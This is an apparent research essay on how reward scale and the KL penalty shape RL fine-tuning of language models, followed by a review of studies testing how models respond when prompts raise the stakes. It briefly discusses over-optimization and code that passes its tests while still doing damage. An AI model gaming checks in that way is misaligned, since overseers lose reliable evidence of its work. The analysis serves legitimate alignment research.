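Many training methods adjust to the size of the rewards, so multiplying the rewards has less effect than the scaling identity suggests, or none. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) sets a target for the KL divergence and uses a controller that raises λ when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when it is below. In the long run this works like a fixed KL budget, since multiplying all rewards by four eventually multiplies λ by four. Each update changes λ by at most 2%, so that takes about 70 updates, and the divergence can exceed the target in the meantime.

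The target applies to the average divergence across prompts. Suppose two prompts have the same spread of rewards and account for equal shares of the divergence. If the developer multiplies the rewards on one of them by ten, the model's divergence from its default becomes about 100 times as large on that prompt as on the other. To keep the average on target, the controller raises λ about sevenfold. The first prompt then accounts for 99% of the total divergence, and the model returns almost to its default on the second, although its rewards have not changed.

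Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in robotics, has a similar mechanism for entropy. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja et al., 2018) describes how to adjust the weight on the entropy bonus automatically to keep the policy's average entropy from falling below a target. Without this adjustment, a developer would have to choose a new weight whenever the size of the rewards changed.

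*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which goes further by removing differences in reward scale between prompts. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

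Suppose a developer trains a model on two prompts, a request for a film recommendation and a question about a drug dose. The developer makes the rewards for the second ten times as large because mistakes there are ten times as harmful. The model writes four responses to each prompt.

| Response | Film: reward | Film: advantage | Dose: reward | Dose: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
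| Middling | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Middling | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Best | 2 | 1.41 | 20 | 1.41 |

The standard deviations are 0.71 and 7.07, so the division erases the tenfold difference. Training pushes the model equally hard on both prompts.

The division does not change the KL penalty, because GRPO adds that as a separate term. For a prompt whose rewards have standard deviation σ, maximizing E[r]/σ − λD is the same as maximizing E[r] − λσD. The prompt with ten times the spread therefore has ten times the KL coefficient on the original reward scale, and both prompts have the same effective precision. If the four responses are equally likely by default and λ is 1, the optimal policy for the original rewards gives the best film recommendation 53% of the time and the best dosage answer 99.99% of the time. When each prompt's rewards are divided by their initial standard deviation, both figures are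 65%.

The standard deviation σ of the rewards changes as the model learns. Once a model almost always succeeds on a prompt, the rewards in a group hardly vary, and dividing by σ magnifies the few differences that remain. If one response in a group of 64 fails and the rest succeed, the failed response has an advantage of −7.9. In the original units of reward, the penalty per unit of KL is λσ, so it falls as σ shrinks even though λ is fixed.

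Other methods rescale rewards across a whole batch of prompts, a step called whitening. This cancels a factor common to all rewards but keeps the differences between prompts, so the dosage question would still have ten times the spread. Mukobi and colleagues found that whitening improved their RLHF runs.

Whitening changes the balance between reward and KL penalty only if the developer whitens the reward before subtracting the penalty. Dividing the reward by ten and then subtracting the penalty makes the reward count for a tenth as much relative to the penalty. If the developer instead subtracts the penalty first and divides the result by ten, both become ten times smaller and the best policy stays the same. Two training programs with the same λ and reward model can therefore respond very differently to larger rewards.

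### Training without the penalty

Some recent methods for training models to reason drop the KL penalty. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary because such training has to take the model far from its starting point. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025) gives a similar reason, and adds that keeping a copy of the starting model to calculate the penalty uses computing power for little benefit.

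Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the learned reward model in RLHF may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't have this weakness. They also stop dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

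With no KL penalty (λ = 0), the best policy is the same at any stakes, as it is for an expected-utility maximizer. How far the model moves from its starting point then depends on how long training lasts and how large the steps are. PPO and related algorithms limit each step relative to the previous version of the model, so many small steps can add up to a large departure from the original. Çağatan and Akgün's middle-sized model still drifted and over-optimized when they tightened this limit to one part in ten thousand.

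The case for removing the KL penalty is strongest where an automatic check captures everything that matters. Checking the answer to a mathematics problem usually does, but running a program's tests may not, since the program can pass them and still do damage they don't cover. These checks also tend to give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure on every task, so a trivial exercise and a critical repair have the same range of rewards unless the developer weights them differently.

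### Changing the price after training

A developer can also change λ after training, by changing how the model produces its responses. One method, soft best-of-N, draws N responses from the starting model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) proves that, if rewards are bounded, the resulting policy approaches the KL-regularized policy for the same λ when N grows. A developer could therefore use a different λ for every request without retraining the model.

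With a limited number of draws, the policy cannot move as far from the default. In the three-action example, the best policy at λ = 0.25 acts drastically 96% of the time. Soft best-of-N reaches only 61% with 1,000 draws, because in 37% of cases none of the draws is drastic. With 10 draws it reaches 1%, and larger rewards cannot raise this further, because no response can be more than N times as likely as under the default. A small N therefore keeps a cautious default in place at high stakes even when λ is badly chosen.

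Decoding-time realignment, from a 2024 paper of that name by Liu, Guo and colleagues, combines the starting model with a trained one. If π_λ is the best policy at price λ, the combined policy gives response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π0(y|x)^(1−η) · π_λ(y|x)^η,

where η is a number that the developer chooses. Substituting the exponential formula for π_λ gives π0(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)/λ), so the new price is λ/η. Setting η to ½ doubles the price, and setting it to 2 halves it. An operator who recognizes a high-stakes request could lower η and bring the model closer to its default, counteracting the effect of larger rewards.

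The formula is exact for whole responses, but language models write one token at a time, and combining the two models token by token is only an approximation. Brown and colleagues' equations show that this is because the value of a partial response depends on how well the model can steer the rest of it, which depends on λ.

For example, suppose the first token commits the model to one of two courses, which the default chooses equally often. The first course always earns 1. The second earns 3 with probability 0.1 under the default and nothing otherwise. At λ = 1, the best policy takes the second course 52% of the time, because it can then make the reward of 3 more likely. At λ = 2, the stronger penalty limits how much it can raise that probability, so it takes the second course only 45% of the time. Combining the default and the λ = 1 policy token by token with η = ½ gives 51%, which still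 slightly favours the second course.

### What a coefficient sweep leaves out

Lowering λ in an experiment has the same effect on the best policy as increasing the rewards, but it doesn't make mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example of a mistaken reward for drastic action, cutting λ to a quarter would reproduce the 57-fold rise in the action's probability but not the fourfold rise in the harm it does. In the experiments described here, a bad summary or an evasive reply did the same small amount of harm at every KL coefficient.

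Experiments that sweep the KL coefficient also cannot show how fast reward errors grow with the stakes, because the reward model and its mistakes stay the same throughout. A sweep also changes the coefficient for every prompt at once, whereas a deployed model receives both important and unimportant requests. The important ones may be of a kind that was rare in training, and a coefficient that works well on average could be much too low for them.

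Quadrupling the rewards and cutting λ to a quarter give the same best policy, but training may not follow the same path in both cases. Quadrupling the rewards makes the objective four times as large as cutting λ does, so a simple training algorithm takes steps four times as large. Some algorithms correct for this. Çağatan and Akgün's smallest model went from stable training to over-optimization when they raised the learning rate tenfold, so step size can matter a great deal. The two changes may therefore produce different models.

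## Tests of language models told that more is at stake

A user can raise the stakes for a deployed language model only by mentioning them in the prompt. Researchers have done this by making gambles larger, threatening bigger penalties for wrong answers, and describing more serious consequences. Several recent models took fewer risks with larger sums of money, but models warned of heavy penalties kept answering questions they were likely to get wrong. These results are compatible because the prompts changed different things.

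| What the prompt changes | Example | Should an expected-utility maximizer choose differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Every sum of money, by the same factor | $5 or $15 becomes $5 million or $15 million | Only if utility is not proportional to money |
| The penalty for a wrong answer | Losing 1 point becomes losing 100 | Yes, it should answer only when it is surer |
| The severity of the consequences | A minor harm becomes a serious one | It depends on which outcomes become worse |

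Only the first change resembles raising the stakes factor s, which multiplies every utility by the same number.

### Gambles worth ten dollars and ten million

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds of paying half or one and a half times its expected value. The expected value ranged from $10 to $10 million. At each level, the researchers paired the gamble with 41 sure amounts and presented each pair 50 times. The sure amount at which a model switches away from the gamble determines its risk premium, the share of the expected value it would give up to avoid the gamble. A model with a 15% premium is indifferent between a sure $8.5 million and an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

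| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About zero | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

The premiums of Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of zero at every level. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the other four models became more risk-averse. These four may reproduce a human pattern in their training data, since people also tend to avoid larger gambles. Alternatively, later training may have taught them to be more careful when more is at stake.

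The size of the increase helps to narrow down the explanation. Suppose a dollar counts as one unit of reward for a KL-regularized agent whose default takes the sure amount 90% of the time. If λ is 23 cents per nat, this agent gives up 50 cents to avoid the $10 gamble, a premium of 5%. The default's bias toward the sure amount is worth λ log 9, which is 50 cents whatever the size of the gamble. The agent would therefore also give up only 50 cents to avoid the $10 million gamble, whereas Claude Opus 5 gave up about $1.5 million.

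An agent with multiplier preferences would err in the other direction. It would normally trust the odds stated in the prompt and be risk-neutral. If it distrusted them, a θ of $25 per nat would produce a premium of 5% at $10, 33% at $100 and 48% at $1,000. The maximum is 50%, where the agent values the gamble at its worst result. By comparison, the models' premiums rose by 8 to 14 percentage points as the stakes increased a million-fold.

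Ordinary curved utility fits better, and it requires neither distrust of the odds nor attachment to a default. A person with $100,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth has a premium of almost zero at $10 and 13% at $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the models' attitude to risk from the value the models place on money.

Other evidence suggests that models do not value money in proportion to its amount. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. The ratings of all nine post-trained models flattened as the amounts grew. Power functions fitted to the ratings had exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. Doubling an amount raises its rating by 29% at the highest exponent and by less than 1% at the lowest. However,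 a utility function with a fixed exponent gives the same percentage premium at every scale, so this kind of flattening alone would not make the premium rise.

Testing a model at one scale can be misleading. In a version of the gamble that paid 0 or 20 tokens with no stated value, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly risk-neutral, and rewording the prompt barely affected it. Someone who relied on that test would not have predicted its 8% premium at $10 million. Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive to how the researchers presented the choice. Its switching point moved by up to 1.46 tokens, or 15% of the gamble's expected value, depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. That shift was larger than the effect of raising the stakes a million-fold, although the token gamble had a wider spread.

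### Gambles for other people and other rewards

The same researchers varied who would receive the tokens, having each of nine models choose for itself, for another AI and for a person. Five models chose differently depending on the recipient, and none of those five took more risk for a person than for itself or another AI. For example, Kimi K3 treated the gamble as worth 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself but 7.8 when choosing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choices for all three recipients.

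The researchers then told the models that more tokens would give an AI more computing power, that more tokens would steer an AI more strongly towards helpful behaviour, or that each token would earn a person $10. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences. Of 42 comparisons with the original gamble, 20 showed a statistically reliable change, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount, which is the more cautious choice. A stakes factor cannot be worked out from these results, because nobody knows how much utility a model attaches to a token with or without an added consequence.

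In more realistic scenarios, a low or high premium can reflect something other than attitude to risk. In one, an AI could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. Claude Opus 5 chose the sure 14, although the gamble's average was 45. If autonomy were money, that choice would imply a premium of at least 69%. But the model's explanation was that it did not value autonomy for its own sake and that oversight could catch its errors. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer. If this one does, the choice is weak evidence of the model's attitude to risk.

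Their pension-fund scenario offered a sure return of 5.5% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly risk-averse. In a sample response, Opus 5 wrote that the gamble had the higher expected return, but that a low return could leave the fund unable to pay retired teachers. An expected-utility maximizer could reason in the same way, since a shortfall may do more harm than an equal surplus does good.

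### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models stop answering when mistakes become expensive. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost P points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model whose chance of being right is c can expect c − (1 − c)P points from answering, so it should answer only if

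c ≥ P / (1 + P).

This threshold is 50% when P is 1, 91% when P is 10 and 99% when P is 100. If a model is 67% sure of an answer, giving it would gain 0.34 points on average when P is 1, but lose 2.6 points when P is 10 and 32 points when P is 100.

Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change the threshold. A test that awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 10 for a wrong one has the same 50% confidence threshold as a test that awards and deducts 1. Raising only P makes mistakes worse relative to successes, so even an agent with no aversion to risk should abstain more often.

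The researchers tested ten models with penalties of up to 100 points. They used all of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 128 questions each from Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The models almost never abstained, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty.

The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + P, so that large penalties do not dominate the average.

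| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit that confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

A program that applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence would have avoided much of the loss, but all four models would still have had negative scores because they were also overconfident. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the clearest example, with an average confidence high enough to justify answering at P = 10. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

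Wang and colleagues suggest that the models tend strongly to answer. If so, staying close to that default would be reckless here. With λ at 1 point per nat, a KL-regularized agent that answers 99% of the time by default and is 67% sure of its answer would answer 88% of the time at P = 10 and almost never at P = 100. The models did not become more cautious even at P = 100, which would require a much larger λ or a default even more inclined to answer. The models may also not have taken the scoring rule into account at all. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it did not measure how the models behaved before training.

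At least two differences might explain why these models ignored large penalties while others responded to large sums of money. The gambles stated the odds, whereas the question-answering test required a model to judge its own chance of being right and then act on that judgement. The models also differed. All ten in the penalty test date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Poker with larger blinds

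In poker, two players must place bets, called blinds, before anyone acts on their cards. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, raised the larger bet, the big blind, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. They tested six models, with 30 sessions of 100 hands for each model at each blind size. Six copies of the same model played at each table, and each player started with 1,000 chips.

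Most models played fewer hands as the blinds rose. The share of hands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 voluntarily entered fell by an average of 4.8 percentage points with each step up. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands at the lowest level, and its share fell by 2.3 points per step. Its rate of opening raises fell faster, by 3.7 points per step. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already played few hands, barely changed.

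According to the researchers' description of the set-up, the blinds rose but the stacks did not, so a stack fell from 100 big blinds to 5. This changed more than the stakes. To multiply only the stakes by 20, the researchers would also have had to give each player 20,000 chips. Folding also becomes less safe as the blinds rise. At a table of six, a player posts the big blind about once every six hands, and at the highest level it is 20% of the starting stack instead of 1%. A player who keeps folding soon runs out of chips, so playing fewer hands is not necessarily cautious.

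The researchers also told the models in the prompt that the game was a research simulation with no real money. They did this to prevent refusals, but it may have made the stakes seem lower.

In a separate test, the researchers reduced one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips and left everyone else's unchanged. Most models then entered fewer hands, although they had fewer chips to lose. Their behaviour may therefore depend on how large a bet is relative to their remaining chips, as it would for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

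### Descriptions of serious consequences

Many real prompts describe a situation without mentioning scores or sums of money, so the model has to work out how much depends on its answer. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) studied this with 144 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. The same professional rule applied in the low-stakes and high-stakes versions, so the right action did not depend on the stakes. Twelve models answered each scenario ten times, and three language models judged whether each recommended action matched the rule. An answer scored 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise.

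The average score was 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. The difference was 9 to 11 points under each judge separately, which matters because the judges often disagreed about individual answers and were themselves among the models tested. The gap exceeded 20 points in 43 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value. High stakes led to better answers in 38 of these and worse answers in 5.

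In the medical scenarios about honesty, doctors had a duty to tell patients what had happened even if the consequences were minor. Llama 3.1 70B followed this rule 100% of the time at high stakes but only 8.8% of the time at low stakes. In the medical scenarios about confidentiality, the potential harm was never serious enough to justify revealing a patient's information. Ten of the twelve models nevertheless did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5% to 30%.

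Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi attribute both results to a greater tendency to disclose information when the consequences seem severe. This tendency helps when the rule requires disclosure and does harm when the rule forbids it. It is unclear which choice should count as cautious, because revealing a secret may protect someone from harm, while keeping it avoids an irreversible breach of trust. A score for appropriateness therefore can't show whether a model became more pessimistic or stayed closer to a default.

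Another large gap, on confidentiality owed to national-security institutions, is less certain. The panel of three judges gave models 88.2% at high stakes and 9.9% at low stakes, but one judge found no difference, with about 75% at both, so the researchers treat the result only as an illustration. No practising professional checked the scenarios or the rules, which came mostly from British, American and international bodies.

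Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, looked for a representation of stakes inside a model. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average for the low-stakes prompts from the average for the high-stakes prompts to get a direction. They report that adding this direction to the activations made answers to minor questions more hesitant, with words such as "carefully", and that subtracting it made answers to serious questions more direct.

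The published examples are weak support for this. When asked whether to go for a walk or do some stretching, the altered model advised careful thought before buying a laptop. In an example about quitting a job, the unaltered model's answer is about leaving an abusive partner. The two sets of prompts may have differed in subject and emotional tone as well as in stakes. If so, the direction would capture those differences too. Even without these problems, the result would show only that the model's tone depends on a representation of importance, not that this representation multiplies anything like a reward.

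### Cautious answers that do not carry over

A model may give a cautious answer because the problem is famous. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, yet people will pay only a small amount to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes answers vary, 26 models named a finite amount and the median was $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 did and the median was $20.

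The researchers then stopped the game after 20 tosses, which removes the largest prizes and reduces its expected value to $21. At the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models now bid $21, as an expected-value maximizer would, so the typical bid rose even though the game had become worse. This is probably because the models could calculate the value of the shorter game. Mikaelson and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why newer models are closer to risk-neutral in simple gambles: the newer models are more likely to calculate the expected value and act on it.

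When the player had $10,000 instead of $100, five models raised their bids moderately, as people would be expected to do, and ten responded weakly or inconsistently. The other 13 bid close to everything the player had, which the researchers labeled computationally rational. Someone who paid $10,000 to play would make a profit only about once in 8,000 games. These models' low bids in the original game therefore did not show that they would protect a large fortune.

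Huang and colleagues' study shows that a model's cautious answer to one version of a problem is poor evidence that it will be cautious on another version. They did not multiply the prizes, so the study does not show how stakes affect bids.

### Bets with unknown odds

The gambles so far either stated the odds or relied on the model's own estimate of them, so they test risk aversion at most. Testing ambiguity aversion requires a choice between known and unknown odds. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of Ellsberg's problem and varied the prize. One bet had a known 50% chance of winning, and the other's chance depended on an unknown mix.

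The study focused on Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched on, which strongly preferred the known odds in the Ellsberg test. When choosing between two bets with known odds, or between a bet and a sure amount, the model behaved almost exactly like an expected-value maximizer, switching sharply where the expected values were equal. Its preference in the Ellsberg test therefore can't come from a general dislike of gambling. It is the clearest case among these studies of a model that is ambiguity-averse without being risk-averse.

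The effect of the prize is harder to interpret because Tak and colleagues describe the models' ambiguity aversion as near-complete, which leaves little room for it to rise with the stakes. When they altered the model's activations to represent sadness, its preference for known odds weakened, especially for larger prizes. This suggests that the size of the prize can matter, but only in a model altered this way. They introduce the test by citing evidence that people become more ambiguity-averse at higher stakes, but the Ethiopian experiment they cite found no significant change on average.

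Even without a ceiling, the share of choices for the known bet could not distinguish the main theories, because an agent with a fixed θ and a maxmin agent with a fixed set of probabilities both prefer the known bet at every prize. They differ in what known chance of winning they consider as good as the unknown bet. For the agent in the earlier example, with θ = 10 and a prize worth 2 units of utility, that chance is 47.5%. It falls to 28% if the prize is worth ten times as much, but for the maxmin agent it does not change with the prize.

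An experimenter could measure this by offering a range of known chances, as Baillon and Placido did with people, and then repeating the test with a larger prize. If the model answers with some randomness, the known chance at which it switches would also be more informative than the share of choices. A larger prize could make the choices less random and so raise the share for the known bet, even if the model's distrust of the unknown odds had not changed.

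### Why the scaling identity remains untested

The scaling identity is a mathematical fact about the KL-regularized objective, so experiments can only test whether a trained model behaves as the identity predicts. These studies do not test that, because they raise the stakes by rewriting the prompt, which can change the default as well as the rewards.

For any prompt, the ideal trained model's log odds between two responses are the starting model's log odds plus the difference in reward divided by λ. The identity describes the effect of multiplying that difference by a factor s while everything else stays the same. Replacing "$10" with "$10 million" changes the prompt, so the starting model's log odds may change too, because people write differently about large sums. The difference in the reward model's scores may also change, but not necessarily by a factor of a million.

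Suppose the starting model takes the sure amount 50% of the time when the gamble is worth $10 and 80% of the time when it is worth $10 million. Suppose also that the reward for the sure choice exceeds the reward for the gamble by 0.405λ in both cases. The trained model then takes the sure amount 60% of the time at $10 and 86% at $10 million. This increase with the stakes comes entirely from the starting model, but someone who saw only the trained model might conclude that training had made it more careful with large sums. The trained model's KL divergence from the starting model falls from 0.020 nats at $10 to 0.011 nats at $10 million.

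The same choices could also come from a model with a different default. If the starting model took the sure amount half the time at both levels of stakes, the trained model's 86% would require a larger difference in reward, and the divergence would rise to 0.28 nats. Because the trained model's choices are the same in both cases, a researcher would have to give both prompts to the starting model as well to know whether the trained model moved away from its default as the stakes rose.

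Huang and colleagues came closest to this by comparing three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in 5. Instruction tuning can therefore make a model bid more cautiously, but the study did not vary the size of the prizes, and instruction tuning need not use a KL penalty.

A direct test would change the rewards or λ while keeping the prompts the same. Researchers could train three copies of one starting model on the same set of choices: one with the original rewards and λ, one with every reward multiplied by four, and one with λ cut to a quarter. They could then measure each copy's divergence from the starting model and compare the second and third copies with the first.
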